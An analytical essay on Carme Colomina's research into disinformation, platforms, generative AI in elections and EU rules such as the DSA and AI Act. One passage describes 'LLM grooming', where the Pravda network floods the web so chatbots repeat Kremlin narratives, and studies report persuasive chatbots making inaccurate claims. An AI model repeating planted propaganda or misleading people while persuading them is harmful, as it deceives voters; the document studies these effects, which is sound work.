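# Carme Colomina's research at CIDOB on disinformation, AI and European democracy

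## What does Colomina mean by information disorder, and why does she put platforms at its centre?

Carme Colomina is a senior research fellow and editor at CIDOB, a think tank also known as the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs. She works on the European Union, disinformation and global politics. She came to research from journalism. According to her staff profile, CIDOB's *Carme Colomina Saló*, she was Brussels correspondent and head of international affairs at the radio station Catalunya Ràdio and the newspaper ARA, and she also ran interregional cooperation in the Catalan government's foreign affairs department. She teaches a course on EU communications at the College of Europe in Bruges. According to her faculty page there, the College of Europe's *Carme Colomina Salo*, she has reported on conflicts in more than twenty countries.

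Much of Colomina's writing is about how false or harmful information affects democratic debate, and who has the power to do anything about it. She calls the problem "information disorder", an umbrella term that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan proposed in a 2017 report for the Council of Europe. She sets it out most fully in *Desorden informativo en la UE*, an article on EU policy that she wrote with Susana Pérez-Soler, a journalist and lecturer in digital communication at Ramon Llull University. They divide the disorder into three kinds (Colomina Saló and Pérez-Soler, 2022).

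Disinformation is false information that somebody spreads deliberately, for money, ideology or some other reason. One example is the invented story, shared before the 2016 US election, that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. Misinformation is false information that people pass on because they believe it, as when a voter shares the wrong date for polling day. Malinformation is true but private or restricted information that somebody makes public to damage a person, an institution or a country. Russian military intelligence did this with the Democratic Party emails it stole in 2016.

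Disinformation differs from misinformation in intent, so the same fabricated story is disinformation when its author uploads it and misinformation when a reader who believes it shares it. Colomina and Pérez-Soler partly deal with this by using a Unesco working group's distinction between the instigators who originate a falsehood and the agents who distribute it. They quote the European Commission's definition of disinformation, which also requires the content to be verifiably false or misleading and capable of causing public harm.

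Colomina and her co-authors avoid the phrase "fake news", following an expert group that the European Commission convened and Madeleine de Cock Buning chaired, which reported in 2018. The group thought the phrase inadequate because much of the problem does not look like news and some of it is not simply false. The problem includes automated accounts, doctored videos, targeted advertising, memes and screenshots, as well as the likes, shares and comments that spread them. The group also thought the phrase misleading because politicians had adopted it to dismiss coverage they disliked, turning it into a weapon against the press.

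### From the feed to power

Colomina and Pérez-Soler describe social networks as the main component of the system that spreads disinformation. They first point out that media organisations used to produce most of what circulated in public, whereas now anyone with an account can upload a story, including governments, companies and lobby groups. They then point to personalisation. Each user sees a different selection of posts and advertisements, based on whom they follow, the interests they declare and the interests the company infers from their behaviour.

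Platforms sell their users' attention to advertisers (the "attention economy", a phrase Colomina and Pérez-Soler take from Thomas Davenport and John Beck), so they earn more by promoting whatever makes people react. False content does well as a result, they argue, because the people who make it package it to stir emotion. Anyone with divisive political material can also deliberately exploit how platforms rank content.

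To tailor their feeds, platforms collect data on their users and even on people who have never joined. Most users do not know how the companies gather or exploit this data. Colomina and Pérez-Soler say that many democratic governments also feel at a disadvantage, because the platforms hold so much information about the interests, relationships and habits of their citizens. This asymmetry of information gives the platforms power over both users and governments.

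Two years earlier, Colomina had grouped governments with the technology corporations. She and the political philosopher Daniel Innerarity warned in *Introducción* (Innerarity and Colomina, 2020) that both knew more and more about citizens' private lives. They were writing in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when states were turning to technology to track the virus. Both accounts can be true, but the later one, which presents the state as another victim, fits more comfortably in an article about why the EU should regulate.

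Colomina and Pérez-Soler cite scandals at Facebook as evidence. In 2018 it emerged that data on 87 million of its users had leaked to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. The leak proves that Facebook guarded its data badly, but not that the consultancy changed anyone's vote. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, passed internal company reports to the *Washington Post* and some thirty other outlets. Colomina and Pérez-Soler conclude from these reports that Facebook fully understood the effect of disinformation on democracies and took no measures against it. The claim that it took no measures goes too far, and it would be more defensible to say that it did too little. Shortly before, they themselves list what the platforms had introduced since 2016: human and automated moderation, tools for reporting false content, limits on virality and agreements with fact-checkers.

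Colomina and Pérez-Soler's best example is Trump's removal from the platforms after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Twitter and Facebook suspended him that day, and Instagram, Snapchat, Twitch and YouTube also took down his profiles. They write that the suspensions became permanent within 24 hours, but Twitter announced its permanent ban on 8 January, and Facebook's suspension was indefinite until the company set it at two years. They object that private companies did this before any court had ruled, with no dialogue or supervision. Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, raised a similar objection at the time. The example supports their argument without any theory of how posts persuade people, because a few executives cut off a sitting president's main channel to the public on their own authority. Criticising the same firms both for failing to act and for acting alone is consistent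 if the concern is who gets to decide. Colomina wants public rules to settle that, which is why so much of her work concerns EU law.

### Companies as powers, and the countries left out

By the end of 2024, Colomina had extended her argument from social media feeds to world politics. *Las otras geopolíticas de la inteligencia artificial*, which she wrote with Galceran-Vercher, borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Governments fight "horizontal" battles with each other over whose rules will govern the digital economy, and "vertical" battles with technology companies. Ukraine is the article's clearest example of companies behaving as international actors. Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Clearview AI and others have worked with its armed forces on technology ranging from drones to facial recognition, while platforms have removed accounts and shared data with governments.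 The article also repeats the claim that the five largest American technology firms are together worth more than the combined GDP of some of the world's richest countries. That comparison isn't useful, because market value is a stock of wealth and GDP is a year's output.

Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher object mainly that the usual accounts of an AI "race" look only at the United States, China and, to a lesser degree, the EU. These accounts treat the Global South, which the two define as places outside the centres of economic, cultural and political power, as a passive recipient of other people's rules. Yet workers in Kenya, India and Venezuela label the data that AI companies train on, often for low pay and without contracts, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, Rwanda and Brazil supply minerals for the hardware. Western firms also try out systems where legal protection is weak. Cambridge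 Analytica used election-prediction tools in Kenya and Nigeria before it used them in the United States and Britain. Some countries in the Global South also shape AI themselves. The United Arab Emirates created a ministry for AI in 2017 and has released open Arabic-language models, which poorer states can use without depending on Washington or Beijing. Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher want such countries to share in governing AI, beyond being consulted about it. They synthesise other scholars' work and bring no new data, but they correct a real habit in the literature of overlooking the Global South and treating Brussels as the natural place to write the rules.

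### Do algorithms do the harm?

The 2022 argument depends partly on the claim that the way platforms rank posts makes public debate worse. Experiments can test that claim, but they can't test whether platforms hold too much power.

Colomina Saló and Pérez-Soler support this claim with a single number. They write that lies are up to 70% more likely to be retweeted, and attribute this partly to emotional packaging and partly to algorithms that reward virality. The number comes from a 2018 article in *Science* by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, who followed stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 that fact-checking organisations had rated true or false. They estimated that the false ones were 70% more likely to be retweeted. That is an average, so "up to" is wrong. They also sorted stories by truth, not intent, so the false ones include honest mistakes, which are not lies by Colomina's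 own definitions. More important, people choose what to retweet, and Twitter did not introduce its ranking algorithm until 2016, near the end of the period. The study is good evidence that people like to pass on falsehoods, at least among stories that fact-checkers check, but it is hardly evidence about algorithms.

A better test is to change people's feeds and see whether their opinions change. Academics did this with Meta during the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. In the best-known experiment, they replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The political content that people saw changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes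 two companion studies. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, in a study of 23,377 Facebook users, cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Andrew Guess and colleagues reduced the number of reshared posts that users saw. Neither change made people less polarised in surveys.

These results appear to count against Colomina, but *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out a flaw in the design. People with a chronological feed still see posts that their friends found through the algorithm and reshared, so an experiment on individuals cannot show what would happen if a whole network switched to one.

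A later experiment on X suggests another reason why turning an algorithm off might do so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report paying active American users in the summer of 2023 to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. X was not involved in the study, and 4,965 users completed the final survey. Because X let people choose their feed, and 24% had been on the chronological one beforehand, the team could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

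Switching the algorithmic feed off changed no political attitude, just as on Facebook, but switching it on did. People who moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological one to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Volodymyr Zelensky. They had begun to follow more accounts run by conservative activists, too. People tend to keep following such accounts after the algorithm is switched off, and Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why switching it off didn't change attitudes.

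The content of the feeds is relevant to Colomina's older argument that social networks displace the established media as interpreters of events. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Still, the evidence for political effects comes from about 1,200 people who had already chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the team could not measure. Democrats' views barely changed. Switching feeds in either direction did not affect party loyalty or affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party.

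Affective polarisation did change when researchers altered people's exposure to particular content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, of whom 1,256 finished the study. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight traits such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these traits then appeared lower in one group's feeds, while another group saw more of them. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder.

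Piccardi and colleagues equate this with roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling, but the confidence intervals nearly touch zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group). The last survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The engagement results only partly fit the attention-economy argument. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, as Colomina would expect, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Pushing the hostile posts down the feed had no measurable effect on the time people spent on X, though a larger study might find a small drop. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, also reports that a platform can reduce polarisation without reducing engagement. If that holds up, platforms could afford gentler feeds,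 and the business model explains less of the harm than Colomina supposes.

So ranking can shift political attitudes, by small amounts and on some platforms. This finding is much weaker than the 2022 article's claim that platforms' algorithms alter people's perception of reality. The evidence is also indirect, because the experiments mainly measured attitudes and feelings rather than belief in false claims. The Meta and X studies also recruited Americans, whereas Colomina writes mostly about disinformation in Europe.

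Colomina has also qualified her emphasis on platforms. In a chapter of *Elections Under Suspicion* written before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, Colomina (2024) says that the rhetoric of certain politicians and the programmes of certain traditional media can spread false narratives more effectively than some of the social networks that lawmakers are targeting. Citing a guide by Jon Bateman and Dean Jackson for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, she adds that television and "trustworthy community members" do much to shape what people believe. The more platforms there are, the less any one company's countermeasures achieve. She says local media and individuals are among the greatest amplifiers of some false stories, and points to the concentration of media ownership in countries such as Hungary, Bulgaria and Greece.

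This is hard to reconcile with calling social networks the main component of the system, unless the answer varies by country and by story, which it probably does. Colomina partly addresses the problem when she writes that online and offline talk reinforce each other. Even so, a law regulating Facebook's ranking system does not cover what a party leader says on the evening news.

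## How does she think generative AI changes political manipulation, and does the election evidence agree?

Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, much of the alarm was about Russia. Alexander De Croo, then Belgium's prime minister, had said that Moscow paid members of the Parliament to promote its propaganda. The Czech government had sanctioned Voice of Europe, a news site it linked to a pro-Russian influence operation. In her 2024 chapter, Colomina calls disinformation an instrument of external interference "but also of internal vulnerability". Disinformation often draws on a society's existing divisions and targets groups thought likely to trust a particular source. Members of those groups may then pass it on, knowingly or not.

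Colomina thinks disinformation can mobilise one side's supporters and demobilise its opponents. Research suggests that polarisation between parties brings voters out by stirring their emotions, and she expects disinformation to work the same way. That is plausible, but it goes beyond the research she cites. She also thinks false stories can shift the political agenda on climate commitments, military support for Ukraine and the reception of refugees, and that this may make the EU more insular. A campaign could shift the agenda without changing any votes, so election results are a poor test of this effect.

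Colomina devotes little of the chapter to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. She mentions alleged AI recordings in the 2023 Slovak and Polish campaigns, and a warning from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about chatbots, deepfakes and cheap fakes. A deepfake is audio, an image or video that AI has made or altered to imitate a real person. A cheap fake is real material made misleading by simple editing, such as slowing a video down, or by a false context.

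She describes the recordings in both countries as attempts to create distrust in the electoral process. That description fits Slovakia, where a fake audio clip that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral two days before the vote. The pro-Russian side won. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) say the clip's effect is unclear. They think distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling probably explain both the result and the clip's popularity. Their explanation is close to Colomina's point about existing divisions.

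Her description fits Poland less well, because the best-known case there involved a mainstream domestic party rather than a foreign power. Civic Platform, then the main opposition party, ran an advert in which a cloned voice of Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki read out leaked emails.

### A forecast about computing power

AI has a much larger role in *Guerras cognitivas*, Colomina's essay for CIDOB's 2026 yearbook. Cognitive war is conflict that aims to change how people think and act. Colomina argues that technology and constant connection have multiplied the power of Cold War techniques. People can make a message look popular by using automated fake accounts, hiring freelancers, trading likes or spreading malicious browser extensions, and she says there is a black market in such services. Sentiment analysis software, which detects the emotional tone of text, can show how people's mood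 changes over time or after an event.

Her examples of AI use come from 2025. During the twelve-day conflict between Iran and Israel, AI videos flooded social networks alongside older tricks such as recycled images and video-game footage passed off as combat. She also says that LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with planted text so that AI chatbots repeat it, took place during that summer's protests in Los Angeles, but she gives no details. In one widely reported error at the time, Grok misidentified genuine photographs of National Guard troops as coming from Afghanistan, but a chatbot can make that mistake without any planted text. Colomina also notes that bots invent things.

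She therefore forecasts that pure computing power, not people, will create future disinformation. She adds that phishing attacks have multiplied by more than forty and deepfakes by more than twenty since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. She gives no source for either figure and does not explain who counted what. Criminals mostly use phishing to steal passwords and money, so even a correct phishing figure would be weak evidence about political manipulation.

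Colomina still calls it limited and biased to treat disinformation as the direct consequence of an outside threat, and says European investigations show that campaigns depend more on domestic resources. This fits poorly with her forecast. Computing power may produce the material, but if campaigns depend on local politicians, media outlets and grievances, people still supply the motive and much of the audience.

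### How much AI content circulated?

AI content certainly circulated in elections. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found incidents involving generative AI in 80% of the countries it studied that held elections in 2024, and classed 69% of the incidents as malicious. These figures don't show whether the content changed votes or lowered trust, which are separate questions.

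Within each country, however, AI accounted for little of the false material found, according to counts collected by Simon and Altay. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI content. The News Literacy Project found AI in about 6% of the examples of election misinformation it tracked in the United States, while Meta reported that AI made up less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms. Studies in South Africa and Bangladesh found that cheap fakes and other simple fabrications were far more common than deepfakes.

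These counts cover only what somebody noticed. Fact-checkers choose what to check, may miss a good deepfake, and see little of what people share privately. AI tools have also improved a lot since 2024, so the low shares may not last.

The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-backed network of fact-checkers and academics, held an expert discussion that November. Farooq and de Vreese report in *Generative AI and Disinformation in 2024 Elections* that the speakers thought AI amplified existing problems such as polarisation and declining trust. Mato Brautović of the University of Dubrovnik described deepfakes of prominent politicians in Croatia's parliamentary election. Most were poor enough for informed users to recognise, though platforms had failed to label them. The panel offered opinions rather than measurements, but these agree more with Colomina's 2024 chapter than with her later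 forecast.

### Can a chatbot change a vote?

Seeing a deepfake is unlikely to change someone's vote. Simon and Altay cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's analysis of 49 field experiments, in which the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections was zero. It is similarly difficult to change votes with AI content in a feed.

Conversations with chatbots seem to persuade voters more effectively. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025) had people discuss candidates with chatbots during the 2024 American campaign and the 2025 Canadian and Polish ones. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,300 participants, a conversation moved support 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale towards the candidate the chatbot argued for. About a third of the effect remained a month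 later. Vargiu and Nai (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025) compare this with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

Stated vote choice is the fairer comparison, though nobody checked how participants actually voted. The effects on it were smaller in the United States than in Canada. The pro-Harris chatbot raised Kamala Harris's share by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump one raised Donald Trump's by 1.4. In Canada, the pro-Carney chatbot raised Mark Carney's share by 5.0 points, and the pro-Poilievre one raised Pierre Poilievre's by 7.2 when it was free to use facts and evidence.

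Lin and colleagues also tested something close to Colomina's claim about mobilisation. After talking to a chatbot on their own side, Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher and Harris supporters 2.4 points higher. A chatbot on the other side did not significantly discourage either group from voting. The turnout results were less consistent in Canada and Poland. This is some evidence that AI can mobilise supporters, but not that it can demobilise opponents. The chatbots argued politely and mostly accurately, though, so the study is a poor test of whether a hoax could keep people at home.

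Experiments with real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform give stronger evidence of mobilisation. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults and had chatbots urge some of them to sign. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, mainly among people who already supported the cause. However, signing a petition takes less effort than voting, and the researchers paid people to take part.

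Experiments give less support to Colomina's emphasis on emotion and targeting. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when told to use plenty of facts and evidence, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to persuade. Personalising the conversation added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These experiments give little reason to think that profiling makes an argument much more persuasive, though sentiment analysis may help a campaign choose its timing or audience.

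In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of the models' checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to fabricate information. The errors therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds. A campaign could spread a lot of false information without intending to lie.

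The best support for Colomina's forecast comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took roughly 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words and began almost at once. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap, but the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human speed and message length.

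So the advantage did come from something like computing power, but people chose the causes, wrote the instructions and paid participants to take part. Outside an experiment, most voters can close the chat window. In their 2025 study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues call this the critical bottleneck, because nobody knows how many people would choose to hold long political conversations with a machine.

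### Planting claims in chatbots

A propagandist who can't get people to talk to a partisan chatbot might try to influence the chatbots they already use. The main suspect is the Pravda network, which republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It had about 150 websites when Axios published *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and describes how one developer excluded the network's sites from a language model's training data.

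Studies disagree on how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found a much lower rate. Working from Manchester and Bern, they gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 5% of all the answers in their study repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

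The choice of questions probably explains some of the gap, because NewsGuard asked about false claims it already knew the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have covered so little that a search turns up whatever else is there. Someone can fill such a void on purpose, so their explanation doesn't rule out grooming, but it suggests that planting text works best on obscure subjects, which rarely include an election's main issues.

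The language of the question also affects how models respond to disinformation. In *Friend or Foe* (2026), Kamińska and Klynina tested four open models built on the same base on ten contested narratives about the war in Ukraine, including denial of the atrocities at Bucha. The model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when they questioned it in Russian, while the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. Testing only in English could therefore miss a problem that affects Europe's Russian speakers.

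### Trust, and Romania's annulled election

The evidence that AI lowers trust is thin. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which people who saw a deepfake found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. Nobody followed up to see whether the effect lasted. Evidence is also limited for the "liar's dividend", the benefit politicians gain by dismissing genuine recordings as AI fakes. Ordinary falsehoods attack trust more directly. Of 662 items that fact-checkers debunked around the 2024 American and European Parliament elections, about a quarter cast doubt on the integrity of the vote. In the European sample, a fifth of the items circulated after the polls closed.

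Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian ultranationalist who had polled at about 5%, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

There is good evidence of covert promotion on TikTok. According to *Romania's Presidential Elections Annulled and Alleged Russian Interference* (2025), declassified documents from Romania's Supreme Council of National Defence described more than 25,000 fake accounts that became active two weeks before the vote and promoted Georgescu. Anda Iulia Solea, a lecturer in cybercrime at the University of Portsmouth, writes that the documents also exposed illegal campaign financing on the platform. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2025) adds that influencers and TikTok's recommender system helped Georgescu, and that the company failed to detect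 or label campaign material.

It is harder to say who was behind all of it. The documents released before the ruling described Russian hybrid attacks but did not prove that Moscow had paid for the TikTok campaign. That December the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for one influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party denied intending to promote him. Foreign and domestic actors may both have contributed, as one would expect from Colomina's argument.

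Nobody has shown how many votes TikTok changed. A recount found no ballot stuffing or direct fraud, according to the European Youth Portal, but a recount can't detect persuasion. The polls may also have missed support that already existed. After the authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, George Simion, a nationalist who campaigned as his ally, won about 41% in the first round in May 2025 but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, a centrist. Demand for such a candidate evidently did not depend on one burst of TikTok promotion, although anger at the annulment may have added to that demand.

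The published evidence on Romania is mainly about accounts, influencers and money, and generative AI is a minor part of it. The court's ruling mentioned AI, and the University of Oxford comment lists deepfakes among the material that spread confusion, but neither established how many voters saw AI content or how it affected them. In Colomina's essay on cognitive war, the description of manipulated likes and fake accounts fits Romania best.

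The annulment itself caused distrust. EDMO's *Undermining democracy* (2024), published within weeks of the ruling, reports that some Romanians felt the court had saved democracy at the last moment, while others believed it had killed it. Sandbu (2026), in *The “Romanian Scenario” as a Security Risk*, traces how people turned the ruling into a "stolen election" story and applied it to disputes elsewhere in Europe. Any fall in Romanians' trust after 2024 could therefore come from the manipulation, the annulment or both.

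## What does she make of the EU's rules, and how have they worked?

In her 2024 chapter, Colomina traces the history of EU policy on disinformation through the European Parliament elections, which she calls its "guiding thread". She starts in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, when the Baltic states were worried about how the conflict in Ukraine might affect public opinion at home. In 2015 the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet, called for action for the first time. The EU's diplomatic service then set up a small unit to identify false stories about the EU in Russian media. Some member states thought the issue had little to do with them.

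The Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's victory in 2016 changed that, and the EU began preparing for its own 2019 elections. In 2018 it published its expert group's report and agreed a Code of Practice on Disinformation with the platforms. The Commission asked the platforms for monthly progress reports before the vote. Before the June 2024 elections, the EU approved two much bigger measures, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets out online platforms' duties, and the AI Act.

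The EU's measures do follow the electoral calendar, but more loosely than Colomina suggests. Her chapter lists the European Digital Media Observatory among the preparations for the 2019 election, though it only started in 2020. The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, midway between elections and during the pandemic. The AI Act's rules on deepfakes did not apply until two years after the 2024 vote.

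### Who polices lawful speech?

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the Code in 2018, followed by Microsoft in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. Colomina Saló and Pérez-Soler credit the Code with ending the companies' claim to be neutral channels with no responsibility for what passed through them, but they think it also outsourced the regulation of public speech to private firms.

Most disinformation is legal. A government that wanted to remove a lawful post would have to justify the removal in court, but a company can remove it under its terms of service. When the EU presses companies to act against "harmful" content, it gets removals that it could not easily order itself. Colomina and Pérez-Soler cite the legal scholar Matteo Monti, who called this the privatisation of censorship. They had the same worry about Trump's suspension from the platforms.

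The Commission revised the Code in June 2022. The new version asked companies to open more data to researchers, report country by country on how disinformation spreads and reduce the money people could make from it, but companies could still decline. Colomina and Pérez-Soler recognise that the Commission had a reason for letting them, since binding rules might have led platforms to delete too much. They never quite resolve the problem that stricter legal duties to fight lawful falsehoods give companies more reason to delete them.

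Their partial answer is to regulate how content spreads rather than the content itself. They think the EU began moving this way in late 2020, when it widened its policy from false content to include coordinated influence operations. They want platforms to disclose how their algorithms rank posts and who pays for advertisements, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether a post is true.

This is why they call the DSA the EU's only strong regulation in the field, a judgment Colomina repeats in 2024. By "strong" she means that the law has binding duties and penalties, which the Code lacked.

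The article is wrong that the DSA requires platforms to remove illegal content only when a judge orders it. A platform that learns of illegal content, for example from a user's complaint, must act promptly or risk liability for it, so companies still make most removal decisions themselves. The DSA requires them to give reasons and hear appeals, which is an improvement, but it leaves them with more of the censor's role than the article implies.

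### What the two laws require

The DSA deals with lawful falsehoods through the idea of systemic risk rather than by banning them. Peers (2025) explains this idea in detail in *The Digital Service’s Act Main Character*. Services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month must assess and then reduce the risks that their design and algorithms create, including "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes".

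If a platform finds that fake accounts could push a candidate into millions of feeds just before a vote, much as happened in Romania, it could change its recommendations, detect the accounts sooner, label campaign material or delete posts. The largest services must also undergo independent audits, give researchers data, keep a public archive of advertisements and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or accept binding promises to change instead.

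At least initially, companies still write their own risk assessments and choose their own remedies. Barrio (2024), in *La regulación de la desinformación en el derecho digital europeo*, calls this supervised self-regulation and considers it insufficient. At least for disinformation, "supervised self-regulation" describes the law better than "strong" does, because the law's strength depends on the Commission's willingness to tell a company that its assessment isn't good enough.

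Two duties in Article 50 of the AI Act cover deepfakes. Providers of generative AI must mark its output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter requirements for evident satire and art. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, except that systems already on the market got a few extra months to meet the marking duty.

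Requiring disclosure will do little against the campaigns Colomina worries about. The requirement doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and a covert propagandist is very unlikely to label a forgery. Marking is more promising because it doesn't depend on the user's honesty, but it fails if someone removes the mark or uses a tool that never adds one.

### The same test at the United Nations

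In 2024 Colomina applied her test of duties and penalties to the United Nations. That June the UN launched global principles for "information integrity", by which it means accurate, consistent and reliable information and systems. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, also wanted a code of conduct for governments, platforms and advertisers. Colomina (2024) says in *Integridad de la información* that the code drew on the EU's experience, particularly in asking platforms to explain their recommendation systems.

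She expects little from the code, because it contains no obligations or sanctions. She also asks how it could work in countries with unstable democracies or no leverage over big technology companies. The EU can threaten to fine a company that wants access to its market, but a small, poor country can't do so credibly. Colomina also cites Article 19, a free-expression organisation, which points out that disinformation and hate speech often come from states. Asking such governments to protect the truth may give them another excuse to prosecute critics.

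The term "information integrity" also bothers her. The UN borrowed it from corporate data security, and she thinks treating public debate as something to secure could make some people more suspicious of official communications and traditional media. In September 2024, UN members adopted a Global Digital Compact that includes commitments on information integrity but is not legally binding, so her low expectations were reasonable.

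### More voluntary measures

On 1 July 2025 the EU's Code became a code of conduct under the DSA. Auditors now check whether signatories keep their commitments, and the Commission can use the Code as a benchmark when it judges how a company handles disinformation. But joining is still voluntary, and X left in 2023. Signatories can also choose which commitments to accept, and in January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos.

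The Commission's next big initiative, the European Democracy Shield, also relied on cooperation. The Commission unveiled it on 12 November 2025 and presented it as a set of concrete measures to protect democracies (Boufous, 2025, *EU Unveils ‘Democracy Shield’ To Combat Disinformation Online*). Quaritsch (2025), in *The European Democracy Shield*, counted about 50 action points and found that most promised voluntary coordination or guidance. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the Berlin think tank interface, noted in comments the think tank republished that the planned European Centre for Democratic Resilience had no dedicated budget and that member states could choose whether to take part.

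According to *European democracy shield*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, enforcing digital law was originally a key part of the plan. EU DisinfoLab (2025), a Brussels organisation that investigates disinformation, thought it naive at best to expect companies to follow a voluntary code while they were demonstrably breaking the law. Colomina's criticism of the 2018 Code and the UN's plan applies here almost word for word. Guidance and coordination may still help election authorities, but they give the Commission no new power over a platform that refuses to cooperate.

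### Fines for other things

The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. According to Peers, X was fined because it sold blue ticks that seemed to show it had verified an account when it had not, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and failed to give researchers proper access to data. The decision came 17 months after the Commission's preliminary findings.

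The investigation also covered illegal content and X's measures against disinformation, but the Commission had not reached even a preliminary finding on either. Still, the grounds for the fine fit Colomina's approach fairly well. Voters can't easily judge who is behind a message if a tick doesn't confirm who runs the account, and outsiders need data on posts and advertisements to trace a campaign.

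The Commission accepted X's proposed corrective measures in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Five days later it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million for failing to police sales of unsafe or illegal products, as Chávarri (2026) reported in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*. South China Morning Post's *EU fines AliExpress US$630 million over illegal products* (2026) calls it the largest DSA fine so far. Temu, another Chinese marketplace, had to pay €200 million, and the EU backed its plan to comply in October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

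Social media cases have continued, but most concern other harms. Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a summary from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes enforcement in early 2026 in terms of children's safety and addictive design. In November the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok was in breach. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission told the company that month to change its "harmful" For You feed because of a "rabbit hole effect". This case at least concerns how posts are ranked, which Colomina has long wanted the EU to regulate.

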